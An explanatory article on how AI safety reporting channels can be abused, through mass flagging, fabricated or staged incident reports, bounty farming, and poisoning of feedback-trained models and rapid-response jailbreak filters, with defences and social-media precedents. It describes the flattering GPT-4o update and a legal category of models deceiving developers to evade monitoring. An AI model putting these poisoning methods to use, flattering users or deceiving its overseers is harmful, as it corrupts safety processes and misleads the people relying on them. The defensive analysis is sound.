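# Manipulation and Poisoning of Safety Reporting Channels for AI Systems

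## What safety reporting channels are and why people manipulate them

A safety reporting channel is a way for someone who has seen an AI system fail to tell an organisation that can act on it. The channel's operator is the organisation that receives the complaints and decides how to respond. It may be the company that built the system, a government office, a security coordinator or a non-profit database. Most of the feedback users give AI companies is simpler. They rate an answer with a thumb up or down, or click a button to object to it. A flag is a one-click complaint with little or no evidence. A report is a description of a failure, with some evidence, submitted for a person to examine. In a high-weight channel, a single report can have far more effect than an ordinary rating, which makes the channel worth attacking.

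Reports concern either flaws or incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting an open-source reporting system, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a written or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it will recommend a dangerous dose, and an incident occurs when a patient takes that dose and falls ill. A tester can check for a flaw by trying the system again, but checking an incident requires records of what happened at the time.

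### The path of a report

Suppose a woman lets an AI agent read web pages and manage her email. One page contains text written to hijack the agent (a "prompt injection"). The agent forwards a private message to a stranger, and the woman wants to report it.

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system has no obvious place to report it. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people either email the developer quietly or post on social media, and neither route ensures a fix. A good reporting form has fields for roughly what Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: the system, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the failure, the policy it violates, and tags that help set priorities. For bad outputs, they also recommend a figure for how often the output appears. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a product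 name is not enough. They also need the model version, the user's location (because laws differ) and how the user reached the model, whether through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports by validity and urgency. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage the submissions and can move reports between the two bounty programmes. The safety bounty covers hijacked agents that leak private data, but not "jailbreaks" (ways of talking a model out of its rules) that only produce rude language.

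Somebody then has to check the claim, by making the failure happen again or by finding it in the operator's logs. For hijacked agents, OpenAI asks that the behaviour recur at least half the time. If the report survives, several things can follow:

- The developer changes the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an account of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started.
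- The developer changes something around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt the night before the rollback, because that was quicker.
- Someone corrects a document. After the same episode OpenAI conceded that its release notes had contained too little, and promised to list known limitations with later updates.
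- A database adds a public incident record, which journalists, customers and regulators can then cite.
- The operator pays. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, by the count in Infosecurity Magazine. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the company's bounty payments for 2025 at over $17 million, a figure that covers its products generally and not only AI.

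### Why a few reports count for so much

A model might receive a million ratings in a week, along with reports from twenty users that it encouraged them to stop taking their medication. If the operator counts each report as one more thumbs down, the approval score moves by about 0.002 percentage points, which nobody would notice. An operator that wants to hear about rare and serious failures has to separate these reports from the average and have a person read them.

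The GPT-4o episode shows what can happen when a company puts user feedback ahead of a few experts' doubts. In a small trial before launch, users liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although none had explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI followed the user results and later described this as "the wrong call". The update had also been trained using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It has since committed to giving such doubts more weight by blocking launches on the basis of qualitative evidence, even when trial results look good. The testers who had doubts were staff, so the case is only an analogy for a public reporting channel.

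*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that one person's bad experience need not mean that the whole system is faulty. It proposes that operators collect reports over time and act when a pattern emerges. One of its models is VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, where an unusual frequency of a side effect is cause for alarm but no single report is conclusive. This design is reasonable for statistical harms, such as a loan algorithm that rejects one group too often. It suits a single catastrophic failure less well, because operators would need to act before it happened again.

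An attacker needs only one convincing forgery to manipulate a channel that acts on a single serious report, but needs many fake reports to manipulate one that acts on the number of reports. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the second risk in their own proposal, listing reports meant to "game" the system among its main limitations and citing review bombing, in which a crowd posts hostile reviews of a product together.

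An attacker would need about ten thousand false ratings to shift the average of a million ratings by one percentage point. Writing one report to a channel where each report carries a lot of weight takes perhaps an afternoon and may achieve more.

### The channels that exist

Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems, including most of the prominent ones. AI developers run some of them. OpenAI has a form for reporting content and a bounty on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programmes. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd, and Google runs a vulnerability reward programme for AI. Mozilla's 0DIN pays for reports of flaws in any developer's generative AI systems.

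Security coordinators are organisations that receive reports of vulnerabilities and help the affected companies deal with them. The survey includes the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, and a scheme run by the non-profit MITRE.

The incident databases include the AI Vulnerability Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor instead gathers news headlines about AI from around the world, so a false news story could presumably enter it without anyone filing a report.

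These channels are poorly connected, and a flaw in one model often exists in others, so a conscientious researcher may have to fill in a dozen forms. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to every party concerned. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations when its developers released it in July 2026. Once the routing works fully, it will deliver false reports as efficiently as true ones. Longpre and colleagues warn that people could abuse the dissemination mechanism if it lacks proper access controls.

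### A channel that the law opens to the public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a mechanism through which "a frontier developer or a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. The form must ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The portal is running, and Cal OES invites the public on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to use it confidentially.

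What counts as a critical safety incident is narrow. The law covers only frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used in training, and it lists four cases:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), or their theft or alteration, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident;
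- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The woman with the leaked email would have nothing to report here. The last case also excludes behaviour that appears during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so anyone who provoked it in such a test would have to hide the test for their report to qualify.

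Reports from the public also have weaker standing than those from developers, because the office "shall review" what developers submit but "may review" what the public submits. The office therefore doesn't have to read a flood of junk, but a true report from a citizen may go unread. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and an unread report would not appear there either.

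The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that their contents go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions for trade secrets. This secrecy makes the channel unattractive to anyone who wants to embarrass a company in public, but it also prevents outsiders from catching a false report. The office may forward reports to other state agencies and the federal government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes any further consequences as unclear. The law sets civil penalties for large developers but none for a member of the public who files a false report.

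### Three attacks and what the attackers want

Mass flagging means filing many coordinated reports to force a result by their number, so the quality of each report hardly matters. The reports may come from many people, or from one person using many accounts that look independent, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The tactic is familiar from social media, where groups report an opponent's posts to try to get them removed.

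One convincing report is enough to create a false incident. A fabricated report describes something the system never did, for instance with an invented transcript. A staged report is harder to catch because it contains real output. The reporter obtained that output under contrived conditions, perhaps by instructing the model to play a part, and left those conditions out of the report.

Bounty farming is the filing of many low-effort or worthless reports to collect rewards. The farmer only needs to fool the operator occasionally, because a text generator makes each report for almost no money and one payment covers the cost of many failures. The best-known problem of this kind arose in ordinary software, in the bug bounty program for curl, an open-source tool for transferring data.

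Attackers can use any of these methods for different aims. Some want to change how a model or filter behaves. A company might want a rival's model to refuse more requests, and someone blocked by a filter might report its correct decisions as mistakes until the operator loosens it. If the operator trains on what it receives, an attacker can also try poisoning, which means placing chosen material in a model's or filter's training data. The GPT-4o update shows that user feedback does reach training, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was manipulating it. Other attackers want money, and some want to exhaust the reviewers so that a genuine report of a flaw they are exploiting waits longer in the queue. Bounty farmers also exhaust reviewers, though they don't intend to.

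Little is known about how often people have tried to manipulate AI safety reporting channels. Published proposals for these channels mostly treat abuse as a risk to plan for, and the better evidence comes from software bug bounties and social media.

### Honest error and the arithmetic of checking

Most wrong reports are probably honest mistakes. A user may mistake an invented answer for a leak of real data, or report behaviour that the developer permits. People are often unsure what counts as harmful. Dai and colleagues cite a study of user-led audits in which participants doubted whether the behaviour they had found was harmful, especially when they did not know what others had experienced. An attacker intends to mislead and a mistaken reporter does not, but a reviewer cannot see intent, only that a claim has failed a check. An operator that treats each failed check as an attack will punish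 many of the people it most needs to hear from.

A check can pass a false report (a false positive) or reject a genuine one (a false negative). How reliably a pass indicates a genuine report depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all incoming reports that are genuine. If the base rate is *b*, and the check passes a fraction *p* of genuine reports and *q* of false ones, the share of passing reports that are genuine is *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*).

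If 5% of 1,000 reports are genuine, a check that passes 90% of genuine reports and 10% of false ones will pass 45 of the 50 genuine reports and 95 of the 950 false ones. Only about 32% of the reports that pass are genuine, so an operator that changed a model after every pass would be acting on a false report about two times out of three.

| | Genuine reports received | False reports received | Genuine reports passed | False reports passed | Genuine share of passes |
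|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check above | 50 | 950 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Same check, after an attacker adds 1,000 false reports | 50 | 1,950 | 45 | 195 | 19% |
| Stricter check, passing 60% of genuine and 2% of false reports | 50 | 950 | 30 | 19 | 61% |

The 5% figure is realistic for software. Meta paid for just over 7,800 of the more than 150,000 reports it received in the first decade of its bug bounty, or about 5% (Meta, 2021). Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) gives nearly 600 valid reports out of nearly 10,000, and Meta (2025) gives almost 800 out of around 13,000, both about 6%. These programmes deal with software bugs in general, so the rate for AI safety reports could be quite different. The other 94% were not all attacks, since honest mistakes and reports outside the programme's scope are also rejected.

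An attacker can change the base rate without knowing anything about the check. In the second row of the table, the check is as good as before, but reviewers must work through 240 passed reports instead of 140 to find the same 45 genuine ones. The stricter check in the last row lets fewer false reports through, but it rejects 20 genuine reports instead of 5. The table also leaves out people who saw a demanding form and never filed a report. The rejected and unfiled reports together make up the deterrence cost of a defence, but the operator's records don't show the unfiled ones.

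## Deciding what a report may change in a model

Even a good check lets some false reports through, so an operator also has to decide how much a report may change once it has passed. Suppose the operator trains a model on *N* ordinary ratings and *k* reports, and counts each report as *w* ratings. The reports then supply this share of the training signal:

*kw* / (*kw* + *N*)

With a million ordinary ratings, 50 reports that each have a weight of 1,000 make up 4.8% of the total weight. If each report counted as a single rating, their share would be 0.005%. To reach a share *s*, an attacker needs *sN* / (*w*(1 − *s*)) reports, where *N* is the number of ordinary ratings and *w* is the weight of each report.

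| Weight of one report | Share supplied by 50 reports among a million ratings | Reports needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | about 111,000 |
| 100 | 0.5% | about 1,110 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | about 111 |
| 10,000 | 33% | about 11 |

The formula treats true and false reports alike. In the earlier example, only 32% of the reports that passed the check were genuine. At that rate, false reports would account for about 3.2 of the 4.8 percentage points.

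How far a given share of the training signal moves a model is an empirical question. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What a few hundred false ratings did to a small model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and IBM Research, examines what one user without special access could do to a model that learns from ratings. The user can choose what to ask and how to rate the answer, but cannot write it. In outline, to attack the model, the user gets it to produce a false statement some of the time and rates that statement highly whenever it appears.

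The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. They had poisoned 200 of these to teach the model that an invented animal exists. They tested the model with a question that offered one true answer and one false one. It chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the variant of the attack. When the researchers put false examples directly into the training data instead of acting as a user, the model chose the false answer 97% of the time.

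Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the weaker variant left the model roughly unable to tell the true statement from the false one. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed, so an operator who ran only a general test before release would not have noticed this loss.

The ICLR 2026 workshop version of the paper keeps these figures and adds much weaker ones. When asked an open question without answer choices, the model went back to what it had known before. This held for the invented animal and for false financial news, in training sets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. The *LLM Hypnosis* poster gives 11% for the invented animal at a large volume of data.

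Insecure code was the exception. With the original 2,000 examples and 200 poisoned ones, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its answers to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overturn what it knows. Models already refuse some requests, so if they are right, false reports sent through safety channels might easily push a model to refuse more, though the study did not test refusals.

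The researchers also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data, this time using false financial news. The untouched model agreed with the false headlines in 34% of tests. A hundred poisoned examples raised that rate by a statistically significant amount, and Hillel and colleagues report a rate of 73% even with 10,000 clean examples included. The 73% figure calls for some caution because the 1 to 100 ratio given in the later version of the paper does not match the amounts tested in the 2025 version. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones push in many unrelated directions and so don't cancel them out.

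If that held at any scale, a large provider's millions of honest ratings would protect it very little. But the heaviest dilution for which the study gives a figure is 10,000 clean examples, and there are other reasons to be careful:

- The main results come from one 7B model, with a second of the same size as a cross-check. Commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.
- Nearly all the experiments used one training method, KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect on the two-answer test was only 11%. Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable, which seems generous.
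- The strongest results for false facts come from multiple-choice tests, and few users meet a model that way.
- One user could hardly supply 10% of the feedback at a large provider.

Weighting reports heavily enough for an operator to notice a rare warning also removes most of the protection that a large number of ratings gives against false ones. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 1% of them each rated one answer, an attacker would need to add about 556,000 false ratings to the five million real ones to make up 10% of the total. If each of the attacker's reports counted as 1,000 ratings, about 556 would be enough.

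This attack requires the user to put the false statement into the conversation before the model repeats it, so an operator could exclude ratings of answers whose content the user supplied. The study did not test this defence, which would also discard some honest ratings, such as those of translations and summaries.

### How a filter turns one report into a thousand examples

A filter that blocks dangerous requests can learn from far fewer cases than a model trained on ratings, because its operator generates more examples from each case. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed that people often broke new jailbreak defences within hours of release, and proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each one quickly.

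The procedure starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes variants in the same style for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. The operator then trains the filter on these variants and on harmless queries. Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three target models. After one observed example of each kind, the best method reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions by 93.6%.

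In the formula, each observed jailbreak has a weight of up to 1,000. The variety of the examples also matters. When Peng and colleagues filled the training set with copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time. When they used 1,000 different variants for each strategy instead, the figure fell to about 1.3%. A varied set teaches the filter a general rule, which will be misleading if the original report is. Copying a report 1,000 times would probably give it less influence than generating 1,000 variants of it, though the formula gives both the same share.

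The experiment did not cover that danger, since an automatic judge confirmed which jailbreaks had worked and nobody submitted false ones. Peng and colleagues did warn that attackers who knew the method might design attacks around it. In June 2026, *Rapid Poison* reported that a few crafted reports could make such a filter block whole classes of harmless requests.

Developers already use fast updates of this sort. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic can learn of a jailbreak from a bug bounty, from monitoring conversations, or from firms that watch public forums and black markets. It can often adjust the filters within one to ten days, but a flaw that needs a new kind of defence takes weeks to months to fix. Anthropic chooses its response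 based on how widely known and how powerful the jailbreak is, what the fix would cost, and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

Responding quickly makes sense here because Anthropic expects someone building such a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a filter added within a few days can still interrupt the work. Peng and colleagues concede that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer could do great harm. Those are also the cases where the pressure to act before checking is greatest.

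### When feedback changed a model without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update. The case involved no false reports, but OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and thinks that training on it probably amplified the flattery. In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

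Capping each user's influence would not have prevented this, because no single user had much. The problem was what the ratings measured. Even if an operator keeps every attacker out of a channel, training on what honest people send can still make a model worse.

OpenAI also had trouble identifying which change was to blame. It usually tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one update. This update brought in user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and it has since begun to add one.

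OpenAI could see that something was wrong two days after the rollout finished, and took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. That is quick for a change that had reached the whole user base. The response worked because the older model was still available and anyone who chatted with the new one could see the fault. A filter that wrongly refuses one narrow kind of question might go unnoticed for months.

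### Four things a report can set off

An operator can let a report change a model more or less, and the options differ in how fast they work and how much damage a false report could do.

| What the report does | When it takes effect | How to undo it | What a false report can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an investigation only | When a person has decided | Close the case | Reviewers' time |
| Adds a test case | At the next release | Delete the test | A delayed release, or a model tuned to refuse too much |
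| Triggers a temporary filter | Within hours to about ten days | Remove the rule or restore the old filter | Harmless requests blocked for everyone while it runs |
| Enters training | After weeks to months | Restore an old model or retrain | A lasting change, perhaps in unrelated behaviour |

Investigating is the safest response to an unconfirmed report. But a real danger continues while the report waits, and an attacker can prolong the wait by flooding the queue.

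A test case is a question or task that every later version of the model has to handle properly. Adding one doesn't change the model, and engineers can read it, argue about it and delete it. But a bad test can do harm if they keep adjusting the model until it passes. For example, a false report that an ordinary medical question elicits dangerous advice could lead them to train the model to refuse all such questions. Each test drawn from a report therefore needs to be paired with a similar but harmless request that the model ought to answer.

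Temporary filters differ in how easily an operator can undo them. In one of the simpler methods that Peng and colleagues tried, a language model writes text patterns that match the reported jailbreak. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, the patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, though they worked less well against altered versions. An engineer can read a pattern and remove it. Another method stores examples and shows the filter the five most similar ones with each new request, so deleting a false example removes its effect without retraining. Retraining the filter gave the best protection, but a false example then influences the learned parameters, and the operator can remove that influence only by restoring an older copy or training again.

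Changes to the main model are the slowest. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, or one every two to three months on average. If a false report affects one update and nobody notices until the next, the operator may have to roll back both updates and lose their other improvements, or train against the unwanted behaviour, which may not work.

A sensible default is to start every report at the top of the table and move it down only as the evidence improves. Once staff have confirmed the failure, for instance by reproducing it, they can add a test. A temporary filter is justified only if the failure is confirmed and the danger can't wait for the next release. If the claimed harm is extreme and checking will take days, the operator may decide to filter first, but the filter should be narrow and should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Training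 should come last, and even then the operator can write its own examples of the confirmed failure instead of using the reporter's text, to limit the reporter's influence on what the model learns.

A forger will naturally claim something serious, so the seriousness of a claim is no evidence that it is true. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, alongside the safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model. It grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors, which should rule out many trivial reports. But reviewers may only raise the initial score, not lower it. If a reporter inflates that score, it stays inflated, so reviewers would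 do well to confirm the claim before they score it.

No developer appears to have disclosed how safety reports enter training. OpenAI has not published how much weight users' ratings carried in the GPT-4o update, or said whether written reports and bounty submissions become training examples. Anthropic says that its filters may change in response to feedback and that it trains such filters on artificially generated examples. It has not published how many examples one report can produce, or who approves them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since knowing the exact weight given to feedback would help an attacker plan. A developer could still state which of the four outcomes a report can lead to, and how many people must approve each.

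### Caps on influence

A cap per source limits how much one reporter can change, however many reports they send. If no source may count for more than *c* reports, then *m* sources can reach a share of at most *mcw* / (*mcw* + *N*). With a million ratings (*N*), a weight of 1,000 per report (*w*) and a cap of two reports (*c*), one source can reach 0.2%, and an attacker who wants 10% needs about 56 sources. The cap works only if each source is a separate person, because one person with 56 accounts could also reach 10%.

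Hillel and colleagues' sweep suggests also capping the number of training examples from any one source. If the count matters more than the share, a percentage cap becomes looser as the provider collects more data. At 0.2%, a source could supply about 20 examples among 10,000 but about 2,000 among a million. A fixed cap avoids this problem, but its size would be a guess, since the effect of a hundred examples in the experiment is weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

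For rapid-response filters, the operator can cap the number of variants it generates from one report. This reduces protection somewhat, because the best filter improved greatly with more variants. As a compromise, the operator can start with a small set and generate the rest after a second person has approved the report or the same jailbreak has turned up independently in the logs.

A ceiling on the combined weight of all reports looks simpler, but it lets an attacker drown out genuine reports without persuading anyone of anything. Suppose reports may never supply more than 1% of the signal. Alongside a million ratings, 50 reports could then each carry the weight of about 202 ratings. If an attacker adds 4,950 false reports, that weight falls to about 2, and the 50 genuine reports lose almost all their influence.

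### Records, tests and rollback

When a report turns out to be false, the operator needs to know everything it changed. A change record links each report to the person who confirmed it, the examples and tests created from it, and the version of the filter or model that first contained them. Engineers should also be able to use the record to trace a strange refusal back to the reports behind it. The record also shows what else the source of a false report contributed.

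Such records are easy to keep while there are few reports, and almost impossible to reconstruct later. They also make it practical to repair a filter cleanly, by retraining it without a false report's examples. Peng and colleagues used a filter with eight billion parameters, and retraining a model of that size is a modest job. Retraining a large model is a much bigger one, which is another reason to keep unconfirmed reports out of it.

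Before releasing a change, the operator should measure how often the new version refuses harmless requests. Peng and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT, and for their best method they set the filter's threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged. This check is useful but is a weak defence against a targeted attack. If a false report leads the filter to block every request of a kind that makes up one in a thousand, the overall rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Adjusting the threshold to hold the overall rate steady could hide even that rise, because the filter would let through a few more requests of other kinds.

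The operator therefore needs separate tests for the kinds of harmless request that most resemble the reported failure. For cybersecurity, a good start would be Anthropic's list of benign uses for Fable 5, which includes debugging, log analysis, patching and questions about historical vulnerabilities. If a filter blocks none of 300 randomly chosen requests of one kind, the true block rate for that kind is very probably below 1%, by the statistical rule of three. Testing twenty kinds would take 6,000 requests, which a machine can run quickly.

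Comparison with the previous version also matters, because some filters block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With such a margin, one more blocked request looks like ordinary caution. An increase in one category right after a change prompted by a report is easier to spot, and reviewers can use the change record to find which report to examine.

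The operator also has to prepare for a rollback by keeping the previous filter and model ready to run, deciding in advance who may order the switch, and practising it. Releasing changes that came from reports separately from other improvements helps too. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it also lost that update's work on memory and fresher data, and a company will hesitate longer over a rollback that removes improvements it wanted to keep.

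Removing a filter can reopen a vulnerability. An attacker might get a jailbreak blocked through the usual route and then complain that the new filter refuses innocent requests, hoping the operator will hastily withdraw it. Complaints about over-blocking should be subject to the same caps, record-keeping and pre-release testing as other reports. While reviewers check these complaints, the operator can keep the filter running but narrow it to the confirmed jailbreak.

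## Telling coordinated mass flagging from a real wave of reports

An operator with more flags than it can read may have software switch on a filter when a model's answers on a subject collect a fixed number of flags. If the number is 100, anyone who controls 100 accounts can switch on the filter. A large user base gives no protection, because the software doesn't count the users who saw nothing wrong.

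Raising the number of flags needed to trigger a response hurts honest users more than attackers. Suppose 1% of the people who encounter a failure flag it. At a threshold of 100 flags, about 10,000 people have to encounter the failure before the operator responds, while an attacker needs only 100 accounts. At a threshold of 1,000, the attacker needs 900 more accounts, but about 90,000 more people have to encounter the failure. A dangerous failure that only 500 people ever see would produce about five flags and reach neither threshold. The operator could instead act when flags exceed some share of all conversations on a subject. That protects subjects with many conversations, but an attacker can choose one that few people ask about.

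Automatic action also removes the reviewer who would have noticed the manipulation. Someone who opened a few of the 100 flagged conversations and found ordinary cooking advice would probably not act on the flags.

Some social media companies do more than count responses. In X's Community Notes, users write and rate short corrections to misleading posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested the core of this system in a simulation on real ratings. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, it found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold for appearing. The simulation left out X's other defences, and X has since added protections against this attack. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at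 xAI. They also relied on rating data that X publishes, so an AI company that keeps its flags private would be harder to attack this way. Still, a rule that requires varied support can be easy to beat if one person can imitate the variety.

### Campaigns on social media

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case of mass flagging against an AI model's flagging system. The documented mass-flagging campaigns all come from social media. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because someone whose chatbot refuses a harmless question cannot tell that false flags caused the refusal, whereas a video maker notices when a video disappears.

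*How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, *China Quarterly*, 2024) gives the closest view from inside a campaign. The researchers spent three months of 2022 in a county-level internet office in eastern China and interviewed 42 current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees and no authority to order a platform to delete anything, so its staff used the same "report" button as everyone else. Platforms gave less weight to accounts that reported too often, so the office assembled a chat group of nearly 100 people, most on loan from other government offices, who reported the same posts within a short time. The staff also welcomed the researchers warmly and turned out to want to use their "fresh accounts".

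The office's own summary for one week listed 301 targeted posts, of which platforms had removed 286 (95%). An officer told the researchers that the reason selected on the reporting form did not matter, because companies skipped their review when enough reports arrived at once. However, the officer could not observe how the companies handled reports, and the office also cultivated contacts there.

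In December 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, disclosed a campaign of the same kind in Vietnam. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), the network falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government, filing hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target. It relied mainly on real people's accounts and duplicates of them. Unlike outside researchers, Meta could examine the reporting accounts directly, but its public summary doesn't give the number of accounts or the share of complaints that succeeded. ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook* mentions a second mass-reporting network, in Indonesia, from a later Meta report.

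Other attackers do it for money. Kayser-Bril's *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, followed a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, through their Telegram group in the winter of 2020–21. They used simple software to report Instagram users hundreds of times. One member said that after Instagram suspended an account, he convinced the company it was his and sold it for $20 to $50. A group in Pakistan sold a reporting tool for $10 and kept a shared list of targets. Kayser-Bril counted about 400 people in 40 countries on the list, many of them religious minorities, journalists or activists. One man on it could not find out whether the group had attacked him, because Facebook does not tell people who has reported them. Kayser-Bril also surveyed 75 British Facebook users, 21 of whom said the company had blocked or suspended them at some point. The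 sample was not representative, and the answers don't show how many of those cases involved false reports.

Sources disagree on whether a large number of reports is enough to get harmless content removed. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021) interviewed several people who wrote or used mass-reporting software. Two of the programmers said the software could not take down a video that broke no rules, although one of them thought the account might be unable to post for a few minutes. A third said his program had removed such videos until TikTok fixed the bug it used. TikTok said a surge of reports neither triggers automatic removal nor makes removal more likely. Academics who looked at the code thought it might have worked when it was new.

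One gamer told the newspaper that TikTok had removed videos of him playing Fortnite for supposed nudity, and that strangers came to his live streams to boast about the removals. He won most of his appeals, but by then the videos had been offline for 48 to 72 hours and the trend had often passed. An AI operator that filters first and checks later gives an attacker a similar period of disruption, even if it corrects every mistake.

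Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, conducted in-depth interviews with creators who had been mass reported. The study found that they had few places to turn for help and that the attacks restricted their access to platform support. Such interviews are good evidence of the harm, but the creators could rarely see who had reported them or why the platform acted. Sarah Roberts of UCLA told the Los Angeles Times that people who get no explanation may suspect a plot, and that in some cases they may be right.

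Newer evidence is thinner. In March 2026 the outlet Inform Africa alleged that coordinated reports had triggered TikTok's automated moderation against Ethiopian creators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* page. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* investigates the cases of five Bangladeshi journalists and activists who lost their Facebook accounts within two days of each other. Unknown accounts had sent them suspicious messages and then withdrawn the messages, so somebody may have abused a safety system without mass flagging. Meta's August 2026 threat report has chapters on five kinds of threat, none of them mass reporting. EU law requires platforms to publish how many users they suspend for misusing their services, as the European Commission explains, but misuse includes more than false reporting.

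*The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) concludes that users of the question site Yahoo Answers were not, in general, exploiting its flagging system. People who filed more flags also had more flags upheld, with a correlation of 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers, even though the site did not penalise false flags. These correlations don't give the share of flags that were valid, though. If exactly half of every user's flags were wrong, the correlation would still be perfect.

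### When thousands of people are right

Suppose a developer releases a faulty update at noon, and by one o'clock 5,000 people have flagged its answers. The flags came suddenly and concern one subject, and many use nearly the same words. The fault is real, and time spent investigating whether the flags were coordinated delays the fix.

Complaints about automated account bans can look very much like a coordinated campaign. In March 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a wave of Facebook and Instagram users who said Meta had disabled their accounts without explanation. Most of the early complaints came from the Philippines, followed by others from the United States, New Zealand, Australia and Indonesia. One thread collected more than 200 comments in 22 hours, many of them little more than "me too". A detector built to find campaigns could easily have mistaken the first day of that wave for one.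 Whether Meta's systems were at fault is not settled, but after an earlier wave at Pinterest, the company eventually admitted to an "internal error", according to TechBriefly (2025).

Honest users also organise. TechBriefly describes a petition over Instagram bans and talk of a class action. The people behind such a petition would naturally tell everyone affected to file a complaint, and might hand out a text to copy. *Call the (Bot-)Police* examines Instagram users who openly recruit others to flag fake accounts that post pornography. They see themselves as guardians of the platform, but well-meaning users can still flag inaccurately, and the study warns that their collective flagging could harm other users.

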